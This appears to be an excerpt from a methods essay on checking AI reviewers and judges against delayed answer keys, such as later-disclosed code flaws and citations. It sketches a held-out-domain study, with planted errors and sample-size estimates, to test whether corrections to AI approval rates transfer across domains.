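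*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI agents' proposals with papers people had published in the same fields. In a blind review by experts, the AI proposals trailed the human papers least in presentation and most in expected success, so a judge who relied on presentation would have missed most of the gap. But expected success is the reviewers' prediction, and only running the projects would test it.

### Checks that arrive years later

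Some answers that nobody can settle today become checkable later, when researchers run the proposed experiment or somebody discloses a flaw in code that people approved years ago, as Lundblad did with the byte counter. If a project records each reviewer's verdict and its date, it can score those verdicts once the evidence is available.

About a quarter of the disagreements in the *TASTE* discussions came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Experiments could eventually settle many of these. Another fifth came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and no later result can show which weighting was right.

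A list of disclosed flaws is an incomplete answer key. If researchers find a tenth of the remaining flaws each year, after five years they will have found 41%, and the other 59% of flawed programs will still count as sound. The found flaws also won't be typical, because people examine popular software more closely and discover easy flaws first. A reviewer's specificity is therefore probably higher on disclosed flaws than on those still hidden.

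Some checks that arrive later still measure approval rather than correctness. *TastyBench* ranked 38 papers about language model training by their citations per month over their first 15 months, and tested whether an AI judge would rank them the same way from a summary of each idea. Citations take longer to collect than votes and come from specialists, but they still record what other people found worth mentioning. The sample was also drawn from papers with at least 20 citations, so it left out ideas that attracted no interest.

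The delay limits what such checks can correct. A flaw disclosed in 2030 can show how well reviewers judged code in 2026, but by then they will be reviewing the work of different models. Delayed checks are more useful for testing old corrections. If a company estimated in 2026 that 90% of its approved code was secure, later disclosures can prove that figure too high, though they can't confirm it.

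### A study that would test transfer

The following design is an inference from this evidence, and nobody appears to have run it. It would use several domains that have answer keys, such as whether code works, whether it is secure, whether it is fast and whether it is up to date. The researchers would hide the keys from the judges and from whoever builds the correction. Unlike Bowman and colleagues' participants, the judges would get no feedback after each item.

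The researchers would estimate error rates on all but one domain, apply the correction to the held-out domain, and only then look at that domain's answer key. They would repeat this with each domain in turn and with answers from several models. The correction would have to come closer to the truth than raw approval, which Fiedler's shared corrections never did.

They would also measure the error rates again after every round of training, using fresh answers from the newly trained model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 0.5 to 0.35, they would need about 170 wrong answers before training and another 170 afterwards. If 40% of the answers are wrong, they would have to check about 425 answers each time.

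Planted errors could supply part of the answer key. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends starting from a verified solution, adding one known error, and comparing how judges do when asked a neutral question and when told to audit the work. The comparison matters because people who know they are looking for errors may catch more of them than they would in everyday use. Researchers can plant only the kinds of error they think of, so the study should also include errors that models made on their own.

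The number of domains would limit the conclusion more than the number of answers. If the correction worked in all five held-out domains, it could still fail in up to 45% of similar domains, with 95% confidence. A domain without any check may not be similar, because every domain in the study would have been checkable.
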